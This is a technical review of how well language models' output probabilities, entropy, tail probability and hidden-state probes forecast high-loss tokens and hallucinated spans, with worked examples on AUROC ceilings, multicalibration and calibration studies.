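How often high-loss tokens appear also depends on how the program picks tokens. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the four-word example after "So long and thanks for", a program using a temperature of 1 picks "that" 8% of the time, with a loss of 2.53, above the cut-off of 2.16. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks "all" about 95% of the time and "that" almost never, so high-loss tokens become very rare at this position even though the model is the same.

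When a model generates text by ordinary sampling at temperature 1, each token is a random draw from the model's own distribution, so no other signal available before the draw can forecast high loss better than that distribution. To find out where the model is wrong, a researcher needs a label from a human annotator, a source document, a web search, or sometimes a larger model used as a stand-in for the truth.

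### Labels that come from outside

An outside label records whether a claim is false or unsupported. The probability of the written token doesn't determine that, so it is no longer an oracle signal, and a detector may use it as soon as the model has picked the token.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested such signals on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked hallucinated passages, defined as those that contradict the source material or lack support in it. Snel and Oh used answers from four open models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and ran the models over the answers again to recover the logits. Each model's answers contained 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

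On the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity separated hallucinated from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. On later tokens, the AUROC of every signal was only slightly above 0.5. A plausible reason is that inventing a name involves one uncertain choice. Once the first part of the name is in the context, the rest follows from it, and the model can continue a false statement with high confidence.

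The result for first tokens varied a lot between answers, and Snel and Oh point out that the annotations are partly subjective. Some of the 0.8 may also reflect the difference between starting a phrase and continuing one. The first token of a correct name can be uncertain too, and Snel and Oh grouped the ordinary tokens by their position in the answer, not within a name or phrase.

The first tokens of hallucinated spans are also rare. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that the probability of a token in RAGTruth being hallucinated is 0.006 after an ordinary token and 0.902 after a hallucinated one. If a detector caught 70% of first tokens and flagged 20% of ordinary ones, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Itkin also scored the answers with TinyLlama, a small outside model. The AUROC was only 0.549 for token log-probability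 and 0.551 for entropy. Itkin attributes the weak entropy result to the use of an outside model, but the test included all hallucinated tokens, most of which continue a span, so the mix of tokens may explain part of it.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports a similar gap between first and later tokens for hidden states. A small neural network reading the states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reached an AUROC of 0.900 on first tokens and 0.716 on later ones. Only 265 of the 10,985 test tokens were first tokens, and the result comes from a single training run. At the network's working threshold, 32% of its alarms for first tokens were correct.

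Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied invented names, dates and citations in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had five models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet to check each entity by web search. Claude labelled an entity hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so the labels are noisy.

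The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of the written tokens, at a layer 95% of the way up the stack. They gave each entity the highest score of any token in it. These are the AUROCs on long answers to LongFact prompts and short ones to TriviaQA questions:

| Test set and model | Token perplexity | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.854 |
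| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.948 |

Token perplexity is the exponential of the written token's loss, so it ranks tokens in the same order as loss and would score 1 against a high-loss label. Here it scores between 0.71 and 0.90, below the probe in every row, which is possible only because the label isn't derived from the loss.

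The probes also had about 25,000 labelled answers to learn from. The TriviaQA figures probably overstate how well every method works, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. That removed the questions it got right only some of the time.

The probe reads the hidden state at the token it scores. This would be a leak if the probe were forecasting loss. It is fair here, but it means the probe can flag a token just after it appears, not before. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) makes the same distinction for whole answers, running the detector before the model generates an answer in one setting and afterwards in another. Late detection can still be useful, so Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold.

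### An unusual synonym and a common misconception

Suppose a text reads "She felt ill, so she made an appointment with her physician", and the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.90 and "physician" 0.02. The loss on "physician" is 3.91, so the token is high-loss. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it, because the two words mean the same thing here. If the model had written "physician", a detector that uses token probability to find false statements would wrongly flag it.

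Obeso and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a baseline that addresses this problem. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how the probability spreads over the groups. Answers that differ only in using "doctor" or "physician" would go into the same group. Semantic entropy did not solve the wider problem, since its AUROC on LongFact was about 0.72 for the smaller Llama model and 0.71 for the larger.

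Suppose the text reads "Napoleon was unusually short", and the model gave "short" a probability of 0.85 because so many texts repeat the claim. The loss is 0.16, so the token is labeled ordinary. That label is correct because the model predicted the text well. But the statement is false (Napoleon was about average height for his time), and neither the token's loss nor the entropy before it would show this. A text that correctly called him "average" could get the high-loss label at that word.

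Itkin cites 2025 work by Simhi and colleagues in which uncertainty-based detectors failed on such confident hallucinations. Hidden states may help detect a few of them. Carmichael reports that on question-answering tasks, a probe flagging 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed.

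## What the output probabilities say about coming loss, and when anything can do better

The model's own probabilities define high-loss labels, whereas a detector of false statements needs a label from outside the model. Once the model has computed its distribution for the next token, we can forecast the label by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that would be high-loss if they came next. This takes almost no extra compute. Hidden states, or any other signal, can improve on this forecast only where the model's probabilities don't match the text.

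### Tail probability

This sum is called the tail probability. For a cut-off of c nats,

tail probability = Σ p(v), summed over every token v with p(v) < e^(−c)

Entropy is the expected loss on the next token under the model's output probabilities. Tail probability is the total probability of the tokens whose loss would exceed a threshold, so it forecasts a label set by that threshold. For a label that marks whether the model's top guess is wrong, the matching forecast is 1 minus the top probability.

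Entropy and tail probability rank two positions in the Jurafsky and Martin example in opposite orders. With a cut-off of 3 nats, a word counts as high-loss if its probability is below 0.0498. After "So long and thanks for", all four possible next words are above that threshold, so the tail probability is 0. One word later, "our" and "of" are below it, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, so the tail probability is 0.06. Entropy is higher at the first position.

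Entropy can even be higher in a context where the model's own probabilities rule out high loss than in one where they make it fairly likely. Suppose that in one context ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.30, but every possible loss is also 2.30, so the tail probability at a cut-off of 3 is 0. In another context, one token has a probability of 0.8 and twenty have 0.01 each. The entropy is only 1.10, but each of the twenty unlikely tokens would give a loss of 4.61, so the tail probability is 0.2.

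Entropy also does not depend on the cut-off for high loss. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2.16 raises the ten-way context's tail probability from 0 to 1, because a loss of 2.30 now counts as high. The lopsided context's tail probability stays at 0.2.

This makes entropy a weak baseline for a probe. Entropy doesn't use the cut-off, but a probe learns roughly where it is from the training labels. Some of the probe's lead over entropy could come from this rather than from anything special in the hidden states. Tail probability removes this advantage without any training. A classifier trained on the model's sorted output probabilities, with the same labels as the probe, would be an even stricter baseline because it could also learn to correct systematic errors in those probabilities.

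Low entropy limits the tail probability. Each token whose loss would exceed the cut-off c adds more than c times its probability to the entropy, so the tail probability can't exceed the entropy divided by c. In the reasoning transcripts that Wang and colleagues studied, about half the positions had an entropy below 0.01. At a cut-off of 3, the tail probability at those positions is below 0.0034, so both signals indicate hardly any risk. High entropy doesn't guarantee a high tail probability. For example, twenty tokens at 0.05 each give an entropy of 2.996 and a tail probability of 0, because each token's loss would be 2.996, just under the cut-off.

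Computing the tail probability requires a cut-off in nats that is fixed in advance. A forecaster can't use a quantile recomputed for each batch or sequence, because that quantile depends on tokens that haven't arrived yet.

### Top probability, margin and varentropy

Three other summaries of the output distribution are common. The top probability is the probability of the most likely token, and the margin is the difference between that probability and the second-highest. A low value of either suggests a risk of high loss. Varentropy is the variance of the loss under the model's own distribution. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) includes varentropy and entropy among thirteen signals for choosing which positions in a transcript to inspect.

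| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Top probability | Margin | Varentropy | Tail probability at cut-off 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 0.8, twenty at 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3.07 | 0.20 |
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hundred tokens at 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Top probability ranks the lopsided context as the safest of the four, although only the hundred-way context has a higher tail probability. The margin can't distinguish an even split between two tokens from an even split among a hundred. Varentropy correctly identifies the lopsided context, but it is zero for the hundred-way context, where high loss is certain. These distributions are artificial, and the signals probably agree more often on real text than the table suggests, but only tail probability is built from the definition of the label.

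### Text sampled from the model

When text is sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, no signal available before a token is drawn can predict high loss better than tail probability. Each token is a random draw from the model's distribution, so the chance of a high-loss label in any context is exactly the tail probability.

Ranking contexts by the true probability of the label gives the highest AUROC on average. For example, two contexts have label probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and exactly one of their next tokens is high-loss. The high-loss token comes from the riskier context with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and from the safer one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so ranking the riskier context higher gets more of these pairs right. The same holds for any two label probabilities a > b, because a(1 − b) > b(1 − a). AUROC is the share of such pairs in the right order, so another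 signal can do better only by luck in a small sample. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) credits this result to Clémençon and colleagues (2008), who showed that the true label probability, or any increasing function of it, gives the best possible ranking.

The original tail probability can rank contexts wrongly when sampling uses modified probabilities. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the lopsided context, the chance of drawing one of the twenty rare tokens then falls from 0.2 to 0.003. In a context with nine tokens at 0.1 and four at 0.025, the chance of a high-loss token falls only from 0.1 to 0.027, so this context now has the higher risk. A forecaster given the temperature can correct the ranking by summing the new sampling probabilities of the same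 tokens.

On human text, the true chance that the next token is labeled high-loss is the total frequency with which tokens given a probability below e^(−c) by the model actually occur in that context. Tail probability is the model's estimate of this chance, so another signal can rank contexts better than tail probability only to the extent that the estimate is wrong.

### The ceiling on AUROC

Even a forecaster that knew the true chance of high loss in every context would usually have an AUROC below 1. Suppose there are only two kinds of context, equally common, with label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. In 1,000 tokens of each kind, the risky contexts produce 500 high-loss and 500 ordinary tokens, and the safe ones produce 100 and 900. Pairing each of the 600 high-loss tokens with each of the 1,400 ordinary ones gives 840,000 pairs:

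- In 450,000 pairs the high-loss token comes from a risky context and the ordinary one from a safe context, so the forecaster ranks them correctly.
- In 50,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the forecaster is wrong.
- In 340,000 pairs both tokens come from the same kind of context, so they are ties and count half.

The AUROC is (450,000 + 170,000) / 840,000, or about 0.738. No signal available before the next token could raise it, because chance alone determines which tokens have high loss within each kind of context.

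Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove the general formula, which they say Clémençon and colleagues had stated earlier without a proof. Let η and η′ be the label probabilities of two contexts drawn at random, and let θ be the base rate. Then

highest AUROC = 1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

where E is the average over random pairs of contexts. For the example, the average is 0.11 and the base rate is 0.3, which again gives 1 − 0.11/0.42 = 0.738.

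The AUROC ceiling depends on how much the label probability varies between contexts, not just on the base rate. An equal mix of contexts with label probabilities of 0.6 and 0 also has a base rate of 0.3, but its ceiling is 0.857. If every context had the same probability, the ceiling would be 0.5. So an AUROC of 0.73 can be close to the ceiling on one text and well below it on another.

On sampled text, a researcher can compute the ceiling by putting the tail probabilities into the formula. Ushio and colleagues prove an error bound of about 0.05 at 95% confidence for a base rate of 20% and 10,000 independent tokens. The ceiling is harder to compute on human text because nobody knows the true label probabilities. Their method can also work with distorted probabilities if the distortion preserves their order apart from some added noise. But that assumption would nearly presuppose the answer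 here, since tail probabilities in the right order already rank tokens as well as anything can.

On human text, the formula still gives a useful benchmark: the AUROC, calculated from the model's tail probabilities, that they would have if they were exactly right. If the measured AUROC is clearly lower, the tail probabilities are wrong in ways that affect the ranking, and a better forecast may be possible.

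### Calibrated overall, wrong in each half

A model can be calibrated on average and still make such errors. For example, suppose a model forecasts a yes-or-no outcome and gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 in every case, but the true frequency is 0.4 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. The forecast is scored by squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast probability.

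| Cases | True frequency | Model's probability | Loss expected from the model's probability | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Second half | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model is calibrated, since the outcome occurs in 20% of the cases where it predicts 0.2. Its estimate of its own loss, 0.16, is also right on average, but it is 0.12 too low in one half of the cases and 0.12 too high in the other. A forecaster that uses only the model's output can't correct these errors, because the output is the same in every case. A forecaster that can distinguish the two halves can predict a loss of 0.28 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

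But that information would also improve the model's own predictions. If the model gave a probability of 0.4 in the first half and 0 in the second, its average loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.12, and its self-estimates, 0.24 and 0, would be exactly right. The separate loss forecaster could then not improve on them.

### Loss prediction and multicalibration

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that this connection holds in general. Their baseline, the self-entropy predictor, predicts the loss the model would have on average if outcomes followed its own probabilities. For squared loss and a probability p, this is p(1 − p), which gives the 0.16 above. They ask when a separately trained loss predictor can have a lower squared error than this baseline, and call the reduction in error its advantage.

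They divide loss predictors by the information they receive:

- A prediction-only predictor receives just the model's output. Entropy and tail probability are of this kind.
- An input-aware predictor also receives the input, which for a language model is the text so far.
- A representation-aware predictor also receives a representation of the input. The representation may be internal, such as the model's hidden states, or external, such as another model's states or an expert's notes.

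A hidden-state probe is an internal representation-aware predictor. In principle, an input-aware predictor with enough computing power could recompute the hidden states from the text, so access to them only saves computation. External representations, by contrast, can contain information that the input lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays and also has the patient's medical history.

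The main result concerns proper losses, which are those that a model minimises on average by giving the true probabilities. Squared loss and log loss are both proper. For any proper loss and a yes-or-no outcome y, the loss has the form

loss = H(p) + (y − p) H′(p)

Here H(p) is the self-estimate, and H′(p) is its slope, which equals the loss when y = 1 minus the loss when y = 0. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. In the first half of the worked case, the forecast is 0.2, so the slope is 0.6. The true frequency there is 0.2 higher than the forecast, so the self-estimate should be too low by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which matches the actual gap.

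The identity shows that the error of the self-estimate is the model's prediction error, y − p, multiplied by a factor known beforehand. Predicting the loss better than the model's self-estimate therefore requires knowing something about the direction of its prediction errors. The proof makes this exact:

1. Let r be the actual loss minus the self-estimate, and let d be the loss predictor's forecast minus the self-estimate.
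2. The advantage is the average of r² minus the average of (r − d)². This equals twice the average of rd, minus the average of d².
3. Since d² is never negative, an advantage of α requires the average of rd to be at least α/2.
4. By the identity, rd equals d × H′(p) × (y − p). So the model's prediction errors correlate with d × H′(p), a quantity that the loss predictor can compute in advance.

Such a correlation is a failure of multicalibration. Calibration requires a model's errors to average out among cases with the same forecast, while multicalibration requires them to average out under every weighting in a class, where the weightings may depend on the input or hidden states as well as the forecast. A successful loss predictor provides a weighting under which the errors do not average out.

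Conversely, if some d between −1 and 1 gives an average of β in step 4, then adding βd to the self-estimate produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². This guarantee is weaker than the one in the other direction. A multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, so real multicalibration failures may yield only small gains in loss prediction.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) had shown how to use a failure of this kind to improve the model. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that if a network is trained with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss, it ends training with either a loss output that is hardly better than the self-estimate or a prediction output that could be improved. The loss output may still be useful during training, by exposing the cases where the predictions are off.

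### Blind spots and experiments

A badly calibrated model can still estimate its own loss perfectly. A model that predicts 0.5 everywhere always has a squared loss of 0.25, which matches its self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues call points where H′(p) = 0 blind spots. At these points, the loss is the same for both outcomes, so calibration errors nearby give a loss predictor little room to improve on the self-estimate. Similarly, a byte-level model that spreads its probability evenly is a terrible model of the text, but its token loss never varies, so no forecaster can improve on its entropy.

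Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public tables of customer data, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. They trained base models from six families and measured each model's calibration error in 13 subgroups of the first data set and 15 of the second. They defined the subgroups by features such as occupation, education and gender, and took the largest error in any subgroup as the model's multicalibration error. They then trained four kinds of input-aware loss predictor to forecast the squared loss.

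The loss predictors' advantage rose with the multicalibration error across base models and loss predictors. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes models, which were poorly calibrated overall, a neural network predicted the loss better in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, its advantage was negligible, even within subgroups. These results support the predicted relationship and suggest that a loss predictor may add little when the base model is well fitted. But none of the base models was a language model and none of the loss predictors used hidden states, so we can't infer from these experiments how large the advantage would be for token loss.

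### From squared loss to high-loss labels

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and losses between 0 and 1, but a next token has far more than two possible values and its loss has no upper limit. Gollakota and colleagues write that many of their results extend to more than two outcomes, but that log loss needs extra care and limits on the predicted probabilities.

A high-loss label is at least bounded, since it is 0 or 1. But treated as a loss, it isn't proper, because a model could reduce its number of high-loss tokens by giving false probabilities. Suppose the true frequencies in a context are those of the lopsided example, 0.8 for one token and 0.01 for each of twenty others. At a cut-off of 3, a token is high-loss if the model gave it a probability below about 0.0498. A model that gives the true probabilities therefore has a high-loss token 20% of the time. If it instead gave 0.0499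 to the common token and to nineteen of the rare ones, only the last rare token would be high-loss, and it occurs 1% of the time. The average loss would nearly triple, from 1.10 to 3.03.

In an appendix, Gollakota and colleagues extend their theory to losses that aren't proper, provided the model is "swap-optimal", meaning that no fixed rule for replacing its outputs with others would lower its average loss. They regard this condition as mild for a model trained on the loss in question. For example, changing every "cat" output to "dog" shouldn't improve an image classifier. But developers train language models on log loss, and replacing the lopsided distribution with the flattened one would lower the high-loss rate. An ordinary language model can therefore fail the condition for this label, so the extension doesn't automatically apply.

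A more direct argument treats the label as a yes-or-no outcome and the tail probability as its forecast. This removes the factor H′(p) and the blind spots it causes. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof hold for any two forecasts of any quantity, so they apply here, with r as the label minus the tail probability. If a probe predicts the label with a squared error lower than the tail probability's by α, the difference between the two forecasts must correlate with r, with an average product of at least α/2. The probe has then found contexts in which the model gives its unlikely tokens too much or too little total probability.

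A lower squared error doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC. If every tail probability were twice as large as it should be, halving them all would reduce the squared error but leave the ranking unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, similarly found that, for classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low, adjusting the confidence scores without changing their order had little effect on which cases were declined. Scores that used richer features of the input could change the order and improve the selection.

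Suppose a language model's tail probability is 0.2 at every position, while high-loss tokens make up 40% of one half of the text and none of the other. The tail probability is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is the same at every position, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that can tell the halves apart reaches 0.81, the highest AUROC possible in this case.

### How well calibrated language models are

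Training on log loss pushes tail probabilities towards the right average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If the total probability the model gives these texts differs from their real frequency, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so training should shrink the difference.

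The same reasoning works for single tokens. Multiply every probability below the cut-off by a factor s and rescale the distribution so that it adds up to 1. At s = 1, the average loss changes with s at a rate equal to

mean tail probability − share of high-loss tokens

If the model's mean tail probability is 25% and only 20% of tokens are high-loss, slightly shrinking the tail lowers the loss. A fully trained model should therefore have little of this error left at any cut-off, at least on text like its training data. However, this argument concerns only the average over all contexts, and it applies within a group of contexts only if the model can recognise the group and adjust its probabilities there.

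Direct measurements of calibration over the whole vocabulary are scarce. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top guess and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct guesses. It does not measure how probability is divided among the other tokens. In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered measuring each token's calibration separately, but in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. They instead pooled the probabilities of all tokens at all positions before sorting them into bins. The resulting error fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2, a 7-billion-parameter model.

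They used ten equal bins, so the lowest covers probabilities up to 0.1. In their formula, that bin contributes exactly the gap between the mean tail probability and the share of high-loss tokens at a cut-off of 2.30 nats. The falling total is therefore reasonable evidence that tail probability becomes better calibrated on average during training. But errors in opposite directions in different contexts cancel within the bin, and those are the errors a probe could exploit.

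In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared entropy with loss in four model families, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories or programs (with the task description for stories and programs), and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The base models' entropy during generation was higher than their loss on the human continuation, and the gap grew with length. The gap shrank moderately with model size on code, but hardly at all on Wikipedia passages and stories.

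The gap between entropy and loss grows because the model's own mistakes enter its context. This doesn't happen when a model scores human text, so the gap doesn't show that entropy overstates loss there. Cao and colleagues cite Braverman and colleagues (2020), who found that entropy matched loss during the early steps of generation, while the context was still mostly human text. This fits the view that base models have roughly the right entropy on average when they score familiar text.

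Further training after this stage, to make a model follow instructions or reason, changes how its entropy relates to its loss. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, by amounts that varied between model families, and left the largest tuned models with too little entropy. Forecasts of a chat model's loss on human text based on its entropy will therefore probably be too low, although they could still rank tokens well.

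Most of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes it as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on these questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* on models from five providers, comparing the probability of the answer letter with how often the answer was right. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better.

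Müller and colleagues also warn that the usual calibration error can hide this collapse. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 90% of them has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The constant tail probability of 0.2 has the same defect.

Results on answer letters are an imperfect guide to running text, where many continuations can be acceptable. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of generating an answer differs from the confidence that it is correct. A model that is 60% sure of an answer maximises its accuracy by giving that answer every time, so tuning that makes its output probabilities overconfident may be sensible for answering questions. Forecasting token loss, however, requires probabilities that match how often each token follows in the text. More encouragingly, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated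 on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of open-ended answers, and explains this by a link between calibration and low loss.

The damage from tuning also depends on the method. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that 12 models became better at sampling from a requested distribution after fine-tuning on synthetic examples, even for kinds of distribution that weren't in those examples. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability from the correct token to the other tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on the same instruction data with and without it. With a share of 0.1, the calibration error on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 0.134 to 0.094 for Mistral-7B, from 0.113 to 0.073 for LLaMA3-8B, and from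 0.343 to 0.125 for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most.

This remedy could make tail probability a worse forecast. A model that learned the smoothed targets exactly would spread about a tenth of its probability over the whole vocabulary at every position, even where the next token is certain. Nearly all of that tenth would go to tokens below the cut-off, so the tail probability would be at least about 0.1 everywhere. The ranking of contexts might hardly change, but the forecast would be too high wherever the next token is easy to predict.

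## Hidden-state probes compared with output entropy

A probe can forecast high loss better than the output probabilities only where those probabilities are systematically wrong. *DOWSING*, by daviskeene, is the most direct test of whether this happens, and its probe beat entropy by a wide margin. It is one person's small teaching project with a single trained model, so the result is preliminary.

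### The high-loss experiment in DOWSING

The language model is a six-layer transformer built with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training GPT-style models. It was trained on Tiny Shakespeare, about a million characters from Shakespeare's plays, and its tokens are bytes. daviskeene describes the model as tiny and undertrained.

daviskeene ran it over windows of Shakespeare held back from training and recorded, at each position, the output entropy, the loss on the next byte and the hidden state after each of the six blocks. Some windows served to fit the loss threshold and train the probes, and the others to test them. Both parts were Shakespeare, so a probe couldn't score well merely by telling Shakespeare from other text.

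On the test windows, the layer-4 probe had an AUROC of 0.779 and entropy had 0.656.

The project's README doesn't state the quantile used to set the threshold, the threshold's value in nats, or the base rate, so readers can't tell whether "high-loss" meant the top 20% of bytes by loss or the top 5%, or how many of the bytes the probe flags would be false positives. The result also comes from one training seed and one random split, and the README gives no confidence intervals.

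daviskeene draws two conclusions of different strength. The modest one is that hidden states contain warning signals that entropy misses. The stronger one is that they carry signal the logits don't, so that the model is "more uncertain than its softmax shows". To get from the two AUROCs to a general claim that hidden states carry warnings the output lacks, one needs four premises:

1. The probe really does rank high-loss bytes better than entropy on this kind of model and text.
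2. Entropy is the best use anyone could make of the output probabilities.
3. The probe reads the model's uncertainty, and not simple features of the text such as position or a preceding space.
4. The gap would survive in a well-trained model.

### Whether the gap is real

Sampling error in the test bytes probably can't explain a gap this large. A standard formula gives the standard error of an AUROC from its value and the number of tokens in each class. Suppose the test set was worth 1,700 independent tokens, a fifth of them high-loss. The standard errors would be 0.017 for entropy and 0.016 for the probe, and the gap of 0.123 would be about five times the standard error of the difference. With only 250 independent tokens, it would still be about twice the standard error. (This treats the two errors as unrelated. Both signals score the same bytes, so their errors probably move together, which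 would make the difference more precise.)

Choosing the best layer may have added a little to the gap, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which uses hidden states to predict whether a model's attempts at a problem succeed, reports the maximum over layers and discloses that the layer was chosen on the same scores. With six equally good layers, independent errors and a standard error of 0.016, the maximum would be about 0.02 too high on average. Subtracting that would still leave a gap of about 0.10.

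Neither calculation accounts for the randomness of training. Another model trained from a different random start could have better or worse calibrated probabilities, which would change the gap between the probe and entropy. The decisive control is to train several models, choose the layer on separate validation windows, and bootstrap over test windows, scoring the probe and entropy on the same resamples. Nothing in the published numbers suggests the gap would vanish for this model and text.

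### What entropy leaves out of the output

Tail probability and a classifier trained on the sorted output probabilities both make better use of those probabilities than entropy does, so they are stricter baselines for a probe.

An even stricter baseline is a logistic regression on all 256 logits in their usual order. It could learn, for example, that the model is overconfident whenever it favours an apostrophe. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final normalised hidden state, so a linear probe on that state can compute anything this classifier can. If the probe did clearly better, the state would contain easily read information about loss that the logits lack. daviskeene didn't probe the final normalised state and lists it as a next step.

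Training a logistic regression on entropy alone doesn't improve the AUROC, because with one input it can only preserve or reverse the ranking of tokens. Training improves the AUROC when the classifier receives several features of the output.

*Confidence Without Cause* contains the best-controlled comparison of a probe with entropy in a larger model, though the prediction target is a property of whole answers, not token loss. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. One family asks for an object's kinetic energy and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all four versions correctly, but the log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.03 nats as the floor area grew from 10 to 80 square metres. The label marks families where this log-probability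 falls by at least 0.5 nats.

Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. They tested it on 135 families, always holding out the whole family being scored:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on layer 18 of 28 | 0.760 |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine measurements of output and prompt | 0.705 |
| The same nine plus hidden states | 0.772 |
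| Word frequencies in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe outperforms the input embeddings by 0.19 and word frequencies by 0.11. It outperforms fitted entropy by only 0.033, and the 95% interval includes zero (−0.074 to 0.141). The size of the probe's advantage therefore depends on the baseline. Adding hidden states to the nine measurements gained 0.067, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.137).

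The probe's probabilities had a slightly lower squared error than entropy's (0.204 against 0.214), but when each signal flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 50 of the 70 sensitive ones and entropy missed 45. The probe's 0.760 also comes from the best of 28 layers and is not corrected for that selection. The sample is too small to show that the two signals are equally good, but the results give little support for reading hidden states when a fitted entropy score is available.

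The nine measurements did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 families are too few to fit them well. A baseline with more measurements is a stricter test only if there are enough labels to train it. A shortage of labels should be less of a problem for token loss, since every token of text supplies one.

Many studies compare a trained probe with an untrained output score. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for example, compares probes on seven models with two such scores, the average entropy over an answer and the answer's length-normalised probability. According to the paper, the probes' distinctive advantage is timing, because a probe can read the prompt before the model writes anything. That advantage mostly disappears when forecasting token loss, because the next token's entropy is available as soon as the model finishes the forward pass that produces the probe's input.

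### Routing experiments on single tokens

Two larger experiments make predictions token by token but measure success by the accuracy of a whole system. *R2R* (2025) describes a router that lets a 1.5-billion-parameter model write most of a solution and calls a 32-billion-parameter model for the tokens where the small one would change the course of the reasoning. Across 7.6 million labelled training tokens, the small model's mean entropy was 3.8 times as high on those tokens as on the rest.

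The router is a small neural network with 56 million parameters. Its developers trained versions of it with different inputs and tested them on AIME problems:

| Router inputs | Accuracy | Tokens sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 42% | 14.1% |
| Final hidden state and token embedding | 47% | 13.3% |
| Final hidden state, token embedding and top 100 logits | 55% | 12.4% |

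The model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so in principle they add no information, but a router given only the hidden state did worse than one that also had the logits. *R2R* attributes this to the router's size, since recomputing the logits would take a matrix of 234 million parameters, far more than the router has. Comparing a probe with an output signal therefore partly measures what a small classifier can extract, as well as what information is present. No router used logits alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden state contributed. The gain from 42% to 55% is also only about eight of the 60 problems in two years of AIME.

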